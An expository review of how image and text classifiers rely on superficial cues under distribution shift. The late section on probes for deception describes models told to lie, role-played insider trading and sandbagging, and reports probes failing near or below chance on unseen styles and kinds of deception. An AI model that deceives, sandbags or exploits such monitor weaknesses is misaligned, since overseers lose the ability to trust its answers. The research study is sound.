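Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to test ordinary classifiers on real objects in unusual positions. They paid people to photograph household objects at home with their phones. For each photograph, an app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of 50 object rotations and one of three camera angles, so a chair might be photographed on its side in a bathroom. Of the 95,824 photographs, the 50,000 that passed checks cover 313 classes.

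ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled web photographs, includes 113 of these classes. Six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on these classes in ObjectNet than in ImageNet. The objects in ObjectNet were mostly centred and unobstructed, so clutter is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. But room, rotation and camera angle all changed together, and lighting varied without being controlled, so we can't tell from the total drop how much each contributed.

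Scores on ObjectNet have since risen a great deal. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* (2025), trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, gets 88.2% on the 113 classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, and 85.4% on ImageNet. It needs no labelled examples, because it compares each picture with the names of the classes. The two scores aren't quite comparable, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes. On all 313 ObjectNet classes, the model gets 79.0%. The smallest model in the family still does worse on the shared ObjectNet classes (71.9%) than on ImageNet (78.4%).

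Further training can raise a model's accuracy on ImageNet while lowering it on ObjectNet. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small CLIP model on captioned web pictures raised its ImageNet accuracy from 64.4% to between 65.3% and 66.6%, depending on the method, but lowered its ObjectNet accuracy from 54.7% to about 51%.

Transformers did worst in the rendered scenes, but this may be because they had too little training data there. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) used real photographs to test changes in pose, shape, texture, context and weather separately, and found that transformers and convolutional networks lost about the same amount of accuracy.

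### Why can one pixel make a difference?

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so when the picture shifts, the layer's responses should shift with it. If the network then adds up the responses over all positions, the total should stay the same. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain that this fails because networks keep only some of the positions, for example every second one, to reduce computation.

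A filter that detects the handle of a mug might respond with 1 when the handle is exactly in the centre of its view and 0 otherwise. If the network keeps only the responses at even positions, they add up to 1 for a handle at position 4 but 0 for a handle at position 5. A less sharply tuned filter, which responds with 0.5, 1 and 0.5 at three neighbouring positions centred on the handle, avoids this problem because the total is 1 in both cases.

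The general condition comes from the sampling theorem, which requires at least two samples for each cycle of the fastest variation in the response. One can then reconstruct the response r at every position x from its values at the kept positions x_i, using a fixed interpolating function B:

$$r(x)=\sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)$$

Adding this up over all x gives

$$\sum_x r(x)=K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

where K is a constant. So the total over the kept positions is proportional to the total over all positions, which doesn't change when the picture moves. Ordinary networks don't meet the condition, and they discard positions repeatedly. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, the final layer keeps only every 60th position in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

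Azulay and Weiss shrank 1,000 ImageNet pictures, placed each on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The answer changed in up to about 30% of cases. With ordinary crops, like those used in training, the answers from VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 changed in only 5% to 14% of cases. So training on randomly shifted crops helps, but mainly for pictures that resemble the training pictures. The anti-aliased network in the rendered scenes blurs its responses before discarding positions, which may be why moving the camera caused it to make errors less often.

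*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) repeated the test with larger, more recent backbones. It imitated a slight turn of the camera, with a column of pixels leaving the picture on one side and a new one entering on the other. The object stayed fully visible in all 1,000 pictures. The table shows how often the class changed for a random shift and for the most damaging shift of the permitted size. In the last column, the test is whether the most similar picture, out of 1,300 from the same class, stays the same.

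| Backbone | Class changes, random shift of one pixel | Class changes, worst shift of one pixel | Class changes, worst shift of up to nine pixels | Most similar picture changes, worst shift of one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| open-CLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 37.6% |

Shifman and Weiss emphasise the last column, where about 40% of pictures fail even with the two large backbones. This figure overstates the problem, because two of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally close matches, and a tiny change in the features can then swap them. The class changes matter more for sorting pictures into ordinary classes. The last column is more relevant to a one-shot classifier that must distinguish two very similar mugs, since it also picks the closest of several similar examples.

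They also offer a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed scoring function examines every possible smaller crop of the picture, and only the crop with the highest score goes to the backbone. If the picture moves slightly, the same crop usually wins again. For a picture n pixels wide, crops k pixels wide and a largest shift of Δ pixels, the probability that the winning crop is the same for every permitted shift is at least about

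$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

This assumes that every crop is equally likely to be selected. With n = 224 and k = 140, it gives 91% for Δ = 1 but only 42% for Δ = 9. In practice, crop selection reduced how often the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's predicted class from 6.6% to about 1.2%, but it also lowered accuracy from 84.1% to between 82.4% and 82.7%. Crop selection can't help much when half the object is outside the photo.

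### Learning to recognise someone's own things

The classifiers tested on rendered scenes and ObjectNet were trained on many labelled pictures or captions, so their error rates don't apply to a classifier trained on five examples per class. The one-pixel results are more relevant, because the backbone's features change in the same way however many examples the decision rule is learned from.

*ORBIT*, by Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), gives more direct evidence. Blind and low-vision people used their phones to film objects they might want to find, such as keys, remote controls and white canes. The collection has 3,822 videos of 486 objects. "Clean" videos show one object alone, and "clutter" videos show it among other things. Many frames are blurred or badly lit, or show only part of the object.

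The researchers trained the backbones on videos from 44 people and tested them on videos from 17 others. Each classifier learned one person's objects, about nine on average, from that person's clean videos. It then labelled every frame of new clean videos or of clutter videos. The table also shows how often the classifier's most common answer in a video was right.

| Method | Frames correct, clean | Frames correct, clutter | Videos correct, clean | Videos correct, clutter |
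|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 65.2% | 50.3% | 81.9% | 59.9% |
| CNAPs | 66.2% | 51.5% | 79.6% | 59.5% |
| MAML | 70.6% | 51.7% | 80.9% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.5% | 53.7% | 79.7% | 63.1% |

(CNAPs uses the support examples to generate some of the classifier's weights directly.)

Frame accuracy was 15 to 19 points lower on the clutter videos. The object was in view about 95% of the time, so its absence explains little of the drop. The clutter videos also differ in background, distance and how people filmed them, so the drop isn't due to one change alone. Results also varied a lot between users. With prototypical networks, frame accuracy on clutter videos was only about 25% for some of them.

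These classifiers learned from many frames but few videos, averaging about six clean videos per object. Frames from one video are very similar, so they add much less variety than the same number of separate photographs. When Massiceti and colleagues kept the number of training frames per object constant but took them from more videos, accuracy on cluttered scenes improved, levelling off at four to six videos. That experiment concerned training the backbone, but it suggests that a new user should also record several short videos instead of one long one.

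Newer backbones do much better on the clean videos. In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023) used prototypes with 25 versions of CLIP and five examples per object. Accuracy on clean videos was 88.3% for ordinary objects and 86.2% for objects that assist blind people, such as Braille displays. On cluttered videos it fell to 69.1% and 54.5%. Each task had 20 objects, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2021, but the gap between clean and cluttered scenes remained. Even with 40 examples per object, accuracy on cluttered videos was 14 to 15 points lower for assistive objects than for ordinary ones.

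The same study estimated how much each problem with a picture lowers accuracy when the other problems stay the same. Here CLIP had only the objects' names and no example pictures. The researchers used ORBIT's clean videos and VizWiz, a set of photographs that blind people had taken to get answers to questions. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Problem | ORBIT | VizWiz |
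|---|---|---|
| Too dark or too bright | 23 | 8 |
| Blur | 11 | 1 |
| Unusual viewpoint or rotation | 9 | 8 |
| Something covers part of the object | 9 | 14 |

Poor framing lowered accuracy in VizWiz but was associated with higher accuracy in ORBIT. This is because people filming for ORBIT followed instructions to start with the phone close to the object and then move away, so the badly framed pictures were often close-ups, which are easier to recognise.

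The figures are averages from a statistical model, not measurements of one scene under different light, so the poorly lit pictures may also have been harder in other ways. The figures are also for a classifier that was given no labelled examples. If the support set includes some dark pictures, the loss from poor light could be smaller.

### Choosing the teaching examples

Personal recognisers often get more examples than the usual few-shot tests provide. In *AccessShare* (2024), each blind participant used smartglasses at home to photograph six objects, taking about 37 pictures of each object. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) used a recogniser trained on 225 pictures per object, taken by nine blind people.

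*Few-shot target-driven instance detection based on open-vocabulary object detection models* (2024) describes TEgO, a collection of images taken under deliberately varied conditions. The training images differ in clutter, in whether a hand is visible and in whether the photographer is blind. The test images also differ in flash and room lighting.

*RoboFind* (Liu, Quan and colleagues, 2026) builds some of this variety into its instructions. Its phone app asks the user for four short videos of an object, from the front, from the side, from above and against a different background. A program cuts the object out of the frames and keeps at most eight sharp, varied pictures. A four-legged robot then searches the home, and whenever it stops at a possible match, the system compares DINOv2 features of that object with those of each stored picture. It accepts the object if the highest cosine similarity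 is at least 0.6.

Using the highest similarity is sensible when the viewpoints differ greatly. If the front and top views had feature vectors at right angles, a new view from above would have a similarity of 1 with the stored top view but only 0.71 with the average of the two. Averaging them into a prototype would therefore lower the similarity for new views from either the front or the top.

In 20 trials with ten objects, the robot found the right one 17 times. If it had accepted the first object it stopped at, it would have been right only five times. The improvement shows the value of checking each object, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare the guided videos with unguided ones, so we can't tell whether varied teaching examples helped. They also haven't tested the system with blind users.

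The robot stopped at 48 objects, and the check was right about 44 of them. No single similarity threshold would have corrected all three of these errors: it accepted a wrong chair at 0.67, but rejected the right suitcase at 0.51 and the right garden chair at 0.46.

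## Do language models show the same fault?

Text classifiers can also rely on superficial cues, such as a particular word, a style of writing or the overlap between two sentences. A developer with a few labelled texts can fine-tune a language model on them, put them in its prompt, or use them to train a probe on its internal activations. Of these methods, only fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

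### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Much of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, as "the lawyer left" follows from "the judge and the lawyer left". The usual datasets contain very few pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. A classifier can therefore do well by checking for shared words, but it will then conclude that "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a mismatched test for this, called HANS. In every HANS pair the second sentence uses only words from the first, but it follows in only half of them, so a classifier that checks only for shared words scores 50%.

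Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested the language model RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning. RoBERTa was trained to fill in missing words, so it can classify a pair of sentences even without fine-tuning. The researchers put a gap between the two sentences and compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes", "maybe" and "no" in the gap. They then fine-tuned the model on 16 to 512 examples per class, with five random training sets of each size. The table compares the original model with the one fine-tuned on 512 examples per class.

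| Training collection | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after | Shared-word test, before | Shared-word test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does it follow?) | 51.1% | 84.3% | 62.6% | 54.8% |
| SNLI (does it follow?) | 49.7% | 88.1% | 64.7% | 50.1% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 35.4 | 82.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 |

(The scores for QQP are F1, which balances missed duplicates against false ones.)

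Fine-tuning made the model much better on the ordinary tests and worse on all three shared-word tests. On the HANS pairs most like the judge and lawyer example, the fine-tuned model was 100% accurate when the second sentence followed from the first and less than 10% accurate when it didn't. In SpurAudio, by contrast, more examples improved accuracy on the mismatched test.

Although 512 examples per class is a lot for a few-shot classifier, the decline was gradual and began with smaller training sets. Training for more or fewer passes over the data didn't change the pattern, so Utama and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of examples rather than the number of training steps.

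They also argue that fine-tuning destroys useful knowledge from earlier training. The original model's scores are only moderate evidence for this, because it got just 51.1% right on the ordinary three-class test, and its higher score on HANS is partly due to HANS having only two classes. Fine-tuning with a penalty on the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones provides better evidence. This raised accuracy on HANS from 54.8% to 60.2% and lowered it on the ordinary test by only 1.6 points, which suggests that the original weights held something useful for these pairs.

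In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 arithmetic problems that fit two rules equally well. Each problem had two input numbers, and the answer was always two more than the first and two less than the second, as in 10 and 14 giving 12. For 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. On pairs like this, where the rules give different answers, 65.3% of the model's answers followed the first rule and 34.7% the second.

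Their second experiment used invented patient histories, each with five possible diagnoses. Some of the training histories included an early suggestion of the diagnosis, which was correct 70% of the time. The fine-tuned model diagnosed 65.8% of new cases correctly without a suggestion, but only 37.0% when the suggestion was wrong. The main comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, which a wrong suggestion might also have misled, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the training examples.

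### Examples in a prompt

In-context learning means putting the labelled examples in the prompt. The prompt might contain sixteen reviews, each followed by a 1 or a 0, and then a new review without a label. The classifier's answer is whichever label the language model assigns a higher probability as the next word.

One theory treats this as a choice among tasks that the model already met in its training. For two possible rules A and B, Bayes' theorem gives

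$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{examples})}{P(B\mid \text{examples})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\prod_{n=1}^{N}\frac{P(\text{example}_n\mid A)}{P(\text{example}_n\mid B)}$$

If both rules fit every example equally well, every factor in the product is 1. The choice then depends only on the model's prior preference, however many examples there are. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove that in this theory the error from choosing the wrong task shrinks exponentially as examples are added. But their proof assumes that the examples distinguish the intended task from every other one, and a handful of similar examples may not do that.

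Si, Friedman and colleagues measured such prior preferences in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023). They gave GPT-3 sixteen examples whose labels fit two rules. For instance, if positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, the label could depend on sentiment or on topic. They then tested it on 1,200 texts for which the two rules give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. They used the original GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

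With reviews, both versions relied much more on sentiment than on topic, length, the final punctuation mark or the presence of a word like "food". With online comments, they showed no clear tendency to follow either toxicity or, for example, the religion or gender mentioned. This is more worrying because many answers followed the group mentioned when the two conflicted.

The next table covers natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. It shows how often the answers followed another rule instead. For the last column, Si and colleagues replaced eight of the sixteen examples with ones that fit only the other rule, to see whether the model would switch to it.

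| Other rule | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-trained GPT-3 | Instruction-trained, eight examples fit only this rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% | 66.0% |
| Government text or telephone call | 89.1% | 39.5% | 85.4% |
| Shared words | 69.5% | 39.2% | 51.9% |
| Length of the second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% | 40.1% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 41.9% | 34.7% | 35.4% |

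Instruction training moved the model towards the standard task, which helps people who want that task but can hinder those who want another. Eight examples showing that the label depended on negation had almost no effect. If each rule allowed for mistakes in 10% of cases, each example would multiply the odds of the negation rule over its rival by nine, and all eight would multiply them by about 43 million. So either GPT-3 started with an enormous bias towards the rival rule or it did not combine evidence in this way. A maximum-margin classifier, by contrast, stopped using the tabletop after just one photograph on the wrong table.

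Naming the labels after the intended rule sometimes worked better than giving clearer examples. It raised the share of answers based on whether a text was government writing or fiction from 28.7% to 95.5%, but slightly lowered the share based on length. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that models given conflicting examples develop strong confidence in both rules by the final layers and can then fail to choose the right one.

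### Planted words and sentences

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave each model four examples in the prompt. They added a superficial cue, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every example with one of the labels. They then added the same cue to test texts from the other class. The table gives accuracy on SST2, a collection of film reviews.

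| Model | Ordinary test | Cue word on the other class | Cue sentence on the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 63.3% | 12.2% | 15.2% |
| OPT-1.3B | 90.1% | 84.3% | 68.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 86.1% | 85.3% | 58.8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 69.9% |
| OPT-13B | 96.0% | 75.4% | 62.3% |

Adding the cue only to the prompt or only to the test texts usually changed accuracy by less than five points, so the large drops came from the pairing of cue and label, not from the oddness of the added text. Writing the examples for one label in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible also lowered accuracy, and this seems closer to something that could happen by accident. In prompts with eight examples, a cue in just one lowered accuracy more than a cue in four.

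Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such cues. That is true of the largest OPT model in this table, but the pattern isn't consistent. On product reviews, the cue sentence lowered accuracy by 34.6 points for OPT-13B and by between 49 and 59 points for the three smaller OPT models. Accuracy on SST2 barely fell for the smallest model, GPT2-base, but it was only 50.2% without the cue, which is about chance.

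These results are consistent with the strong preference for sentiment that Si and colleagues found. OPT-13B still labelled most reviews by sentiment when the cue pointed to the opposite label, so the cue weakened the preference without reversing it. GPT2-large, which was poor at recognising sentiment, mostly followed the cue. This fits the general point that a cue matters more when the core feature is hard for the model to use.

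### Format and order

Sensitivity to a prompt's format is a different problem from reliance on shortcuts. The examples and the new text normally share one format, so the format isn't correlated with either class and a classifier can't use it to tell them apart. Changing the format alters every input regardless of class, much as changing the light would alter every photograph.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the prompt's spacing, capitalization, separators and numbering style. One format might use "Passage:" and another "PASSAGE -", with the same examples in the same order. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten plausible formats and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst. The median difference was 7.5 points, and on one task it reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B.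 Larger models and more examples didn't remove the effect. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

Later models have the same weakness. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between examples in the prompt. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy with the best and worst separators differed by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-70B was no less sensitive to the choice of separator than the smaller Llama. Telling the model which separator the prompt used improved accuracy, by 14 points for Qwen.

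GPT-4o had the widest range, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an @ sign. But its average over all 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark accounts for more than half of the variance. A user who picks a normal separator is therefore unlikely to lose 46 points, though someone who picked a bad one couldn't tell from the prompt.

The order of the examples matters less than early results suggested, when researchers reported changes of tens of points for GPT-3. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 nano. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged about 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. GPT-5 nano was no more stable than the other models, with 2.3 points across orders and 2.0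 across sets. Some tasks are much less stable, such as the vulnerability detection described earlier.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one reason why the order of examples in a prompt may not matter much on average. Some parts of the network give more weight to later examples and others cancel this effect, so shuffling twelve examples leaves the average margin unchanged. For classification, order tends to matter less as the number of examples grows, but *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that for reasoning tasks with worked solutions, each added example made order more important.

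### How much of this remains in current models?

More capable models are usually less sensitive to small changes in the prompt, but not always. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5, though still sensitive. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 11 classification tasks in which larger models coped better with small prompt changes, and including examples in the prompt could also help. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models, with 140,000 outputs, and found that sensitivity to format differed sharply between them. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) found that small changes in phrasing had a small but measurable effect on natural language inference.

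Tong and colleagues tested how two Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, handle a misleading surface feature. Their prompts used multiplication signs in examples whose answers were sums. When every example used the same wrong sign, the models' confidence in the right answer recovered as the number of examples grew. When the signs varied from example to example, confidence stayed low and unstable. The larger model was somewhat steadier. These results suggest that the models can learn to disregard a misleading symbol, but only if the examples use it consistently.

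*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with examples that all followed a false rule, such as a pseudo-scientific theory. The wording hinted that the rule was, for instance, someone's private theory, and the final question asked for the real answer. Of the answers that matched either the facts or the false rule, 55% were factual for GPT-5.6 Sol, 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and between 37% and 45% for each of the other four models. In further tests on Qwen3 models, removing the examples raised the factual share by about 30 percentage points on average, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 7.5.

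This fault is somewhat different from the classifiers' fault, because the examples specify the false rule clearly and the model's mistake is to apply it where it doesn't belong. Some of this behaviour is useful, since a user who provides examples usually wants the model to follow them. But the result shows that a few consistent examples still strongly influence the best models, even when they contradict textbook facts. Tests of separators, word order and false theories don't show how much a planted word would affect GPT-5.6 Sol.

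### Probes for deception

A language model represents each piece of a text as a list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. To train a probe, researchers choose a layer and record these numbers for each labelled response, either at the last word or averaged over the response. Logistic regression then looks for weights w and a constant b such that

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for one class and close to 0 for the other, where h stands for the recorded numbers. This is a linear layer on a frozen backbone, as in the image experiments.

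Several groups have trained probes to detect when a model's response is deceptive. They usually measure success by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a deceptive response above an honest one (0.5 for guessing). The probes often exceed 0.96 on clean test data.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) examined four sizes of the Gemma 3 language model, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Kumar trained the probes on 60% of the questions, far more data than a few-shot classifier usually has. But all of it came from the same two instructions, like hundreds of photographs of mugs on the same two tables.

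On clean test questions, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a small child or a robot. The average AUROC over these styles was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the largest model's probe was, on average, no better than chance.

To test whether more varied training would help, Kumar added training examples in four of the styles and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Varied training explains at most part of the larger model's increase from 0.485 to 0.983, because the second experiment also used a different layer of that model, and a probe trained there without the extra styles already scored much higher than 0.485.

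| Unseen style, 27B model | Layer 27, ordinary training | Layer 34, ordinary training | Layer 34, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

At the same layer, varied training raised the average by only 0.06, a useful gain because it closed most of the remaining gap. But most of the recovery came from changing the layer. Nothing in the clean test results justified that change, since every layer beyond the first third of the network had an AUROC above 0.996 on clean data. This is another case of underspecification, with probes that differ in layer instead of random seed. The effect of layer also makes the comparison between model sizes doubtful, because Kumar used a different layer for each size.

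### What had the probe learned?

Many of the supposedly false answers were true. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the responses to the instruction to lie still contained the correct answer. The 27B probe scored these just as confidently, with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for responses that passed the check for a false answer. (The check was crude, because it only looked for the exact wording of the correct answer. It counted "World War II" as a lie when the expected answer was "WWII".)

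So the probe mainly detected that the model had been told to lie, whether or not it then did so. That instruction is a superficial cue if the goal is to detect lies, but it may be close to the core feature if the goal is to learn what the model was trying to do. Varying the style of the examples can't separate these readings, because every deceptive example began with the same instruction to give a false answer.

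The probes also failed on other kinds of deception. With the 27B model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. A score of 0.147 is much worse than guessing, and means the probe mostly rated honest responses as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. Choosing a layer that suited the new kind of deception didn't help on average.

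Kumar concludes that no single direction in the activations represents deception, partly because a probe limited to the direction in which the activations vary most had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But that direction needn't be the one that separates the classes, and an ordinary linear probe also scores every response along a single direction, w. The failures on other kinds of deception are better evidence, although there may still be a common direction that training on these sets didn't find.

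Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for this fault more directly. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B using role-played deception and tested it in three other settings. In two of these, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and either reports on the trade or answers a direct question about it. In the third, called sandbagging, the model deliberately does badly on a test. The AUROC was 0.706 for the reports, 0.874 for the direct questions and 0.606 for sandbagging.

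They then kept only the first 100 principal components of the activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the training data varies most. Probes trained on each new setting itself, using only these components, had an AUROC between 0.869 and 0.950, so the components contained the necessary information.

Next, a search built up a small set of components for each setting:

1. It started with no components and tried adding each of the 100 in turn.
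2. For every candidate set, it trained a probe on the role-play examples alone.
3. It kept the component that most improved the AUROC in the new setting.
4. It stopped when no further component helped by more than 0.001.

With only 8 to 15 components selected by the search, the AUROC rose to about 0.93 for the reports and 0.83 for sandbagging, although the probe's weights still came entirely from role-play. The search used labelled examples from the new setting to choose the components, so these results are an upper limit, and someone without such labels could not use this method.

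Finding these components from the role-play data alone was much harder. The components with the largest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full set of activations. Choosing the components along which the data varied most worked only in the easiest setting. Yoo and Skapars then had a language model read the training examples at the two extremes of each component, describe the difference, and rate how well it would carry over to other settings. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for the reports, 78% of the possible gain, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for sandbagging, 25% of the possible gain. These results are for one model and one source of training examples.

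### A failed probe or narrow examples?

One possible explanation for these failures is that the model represents deception but the probe didn't find it. The search by Yoo and Skapars supports this to some extent, since the same role-play examples produced a much better probe when it could use only certain components. Kumar's comparison of two layers also supports it, because the same examples gave a good probe at one layer and one that was nearly useless with unfamiliar styles at the other.

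On the other reading, the examples were too narrow to specify the concept. This seems to me the better explanation, because in both studies several probes fit the training data about equally well, and nothing in that data showed which would transfer. That information came from labelled examples of the new setting, descriptions of the components, or responses in other styles. A better learning method can favour rules that are more likely to transfer, but the basis for that preference has to come from outside the training data.

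A language model may also have no single concept of deception for a probe to find. People use "deceptive" for false answers, role-played lies and deliberate failure on a test, and the model may represent these in largely separate ways. If so, examples of one kind couldn't teach a probe to recognize the others, however well it learned from them. Kumar's poor results across different kinds of deception fit this, but the small sets of components that Yoo and Skapars found suggest that at least some of the kinds have something in common.

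Varying the training examples helps a probe only with the features that are varied. Kumar tested the probe on styles it had not seen in training, but the questions came from the same sources and the instructions to lie had the same wording, so its score of 0.983 does not guarantee that it would detect another kind of deception. A data set kept entirely out of training is a harder and more useful test.

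## Do large pretrained models remove the fault?

The billions of pictures used to train a large backbone probably include mugs on every kind of table. The hopeful view is that the backbone already represents the core features, so a few labelled examples only have to select them. Learning to recognise straight sides in any light takes a lot of varied data, but five photographs might be enough to pick out straight sides as the feature that matters.

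Class names can help with this choice, because a name carries no trace of the user's oak desk. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* calculates how much a name is worth. It assumes that the features of a class's images scatter around a centre with variance σ², and that the features t of the class name miss this centre with variance τ². The best estimate of the centre from n images with average x̄ is then

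$$\hat m=\frac{n\,\bar x+\kappa\,t}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

so the name counts as κ extra images. The best value of κ was about 4 for CLIP and 8 for PE-Core-L, a newer backbone.

Suppose the name "straight mug" has the right shape value and a table value of 0. With κ = 4 and five photographs, the prototype's table value falls from 3 to 1.67. The straight mug on the other mug's table then scores 1 − 5 = −4, compared with −8 without the name. With a single photograph, it scores −0.8. Adding the name raises the score in both cases but doesn't correct the mistake, and it has less effect as the number of photographs grows.

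The usual objection to the hopeful view is that a pretrained backbone also represents superficial cues, and a classifier learned from a few labels may rely on them. In SpurAudio, for instance, most of the large audio networks had gaps about as wide as those of the small ones.

Some of these cues are invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) study the traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in a picture's pixels. Even in web data, these traces correlate with what a picture shows. For example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. The researchers recompressed ImageNet pictures with 22 different JPEG settings, assigned each class its own setting, and varied how many of the class's pictures used it. The more of a class's pictures used its setting, the more the trained network's accuracy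 depended on whether a test picture had the same compression as stored examples of the right class or of the wrong ones. If each class in a support set was photographed with a different phone, the set could therefore contain a cue that nobody notices.

Hospitals leave similar traces on tissue images. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a comparison of ten pathology backbones. For nine of them, a classifier could identify a slide's hospital from the backbone's features with 93% to 99% accuracy.

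Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether classifiers pick up this information. They trained classifiers on six frozen backbones, using four collections that each had 204 to 626 slides from two hospitals. They strengthened the association between hospital and diagnosis from one training set to the next while keeping the number of slides the same. Hospital and diagnosis were always independent in the test slides. Accuracy generally fell as the association in the training set grew stronger.

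The choice of backbone mattered a lot. For two types of breast cancer, CONCH and KEEP, both trained on images paired with text, averaged 88.8% and 85.7% over the whole range of associations. The other four averaged 62% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. But on a second breast cancer collection, KEEP averaged only 54.8%. A low average can also mean the task was hard for that backbone from the start.

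### Effective and relative robustness

In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) asked whether large backbones and robustness methods that work with full datasets also work with fewer labels. They trained classifiers on 1, 5 or about 13 ImageNet images per class and tested them on five shifted collections: sketches; artworks and other renditions; pictures that an older network had misclassified; ObjectNet; and a new sample of ordinary photographs.

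They also used two kinds of specialised images, with larger training sets. For one, they trained on 1,370 to 25,931 camera-trap pictures of 182 kinds of animal and tested on pictures from new cameras. For the other, they trained on 1,500 to 15,000 tissue images per class, with or without tumour, and tested on images from a new hospital.

A better classifier usually does better on shifted data too, so a high score there needn't mean that it copes especially well with the shift. Effective robustness corrects for this. Singh and colleagues plotted accuracy on shifted data against ordinary accuracy for a set of standard models, and fitted the curve

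$$\beta(x)=\sigma\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where x is ordinary accuracy and σ is here the inverse of the logit. The effective robustness of a model is the distance between its accuracy on shifted data and this prediction:

$$\rho=A_{\text{shifted}}-\beta(A_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Relative robustness is the improvement over a reference model on the same shifted data:

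$$\tau=A_{\text{shifted}}-A_{\text{shifted}}^{\text{reference}}$$

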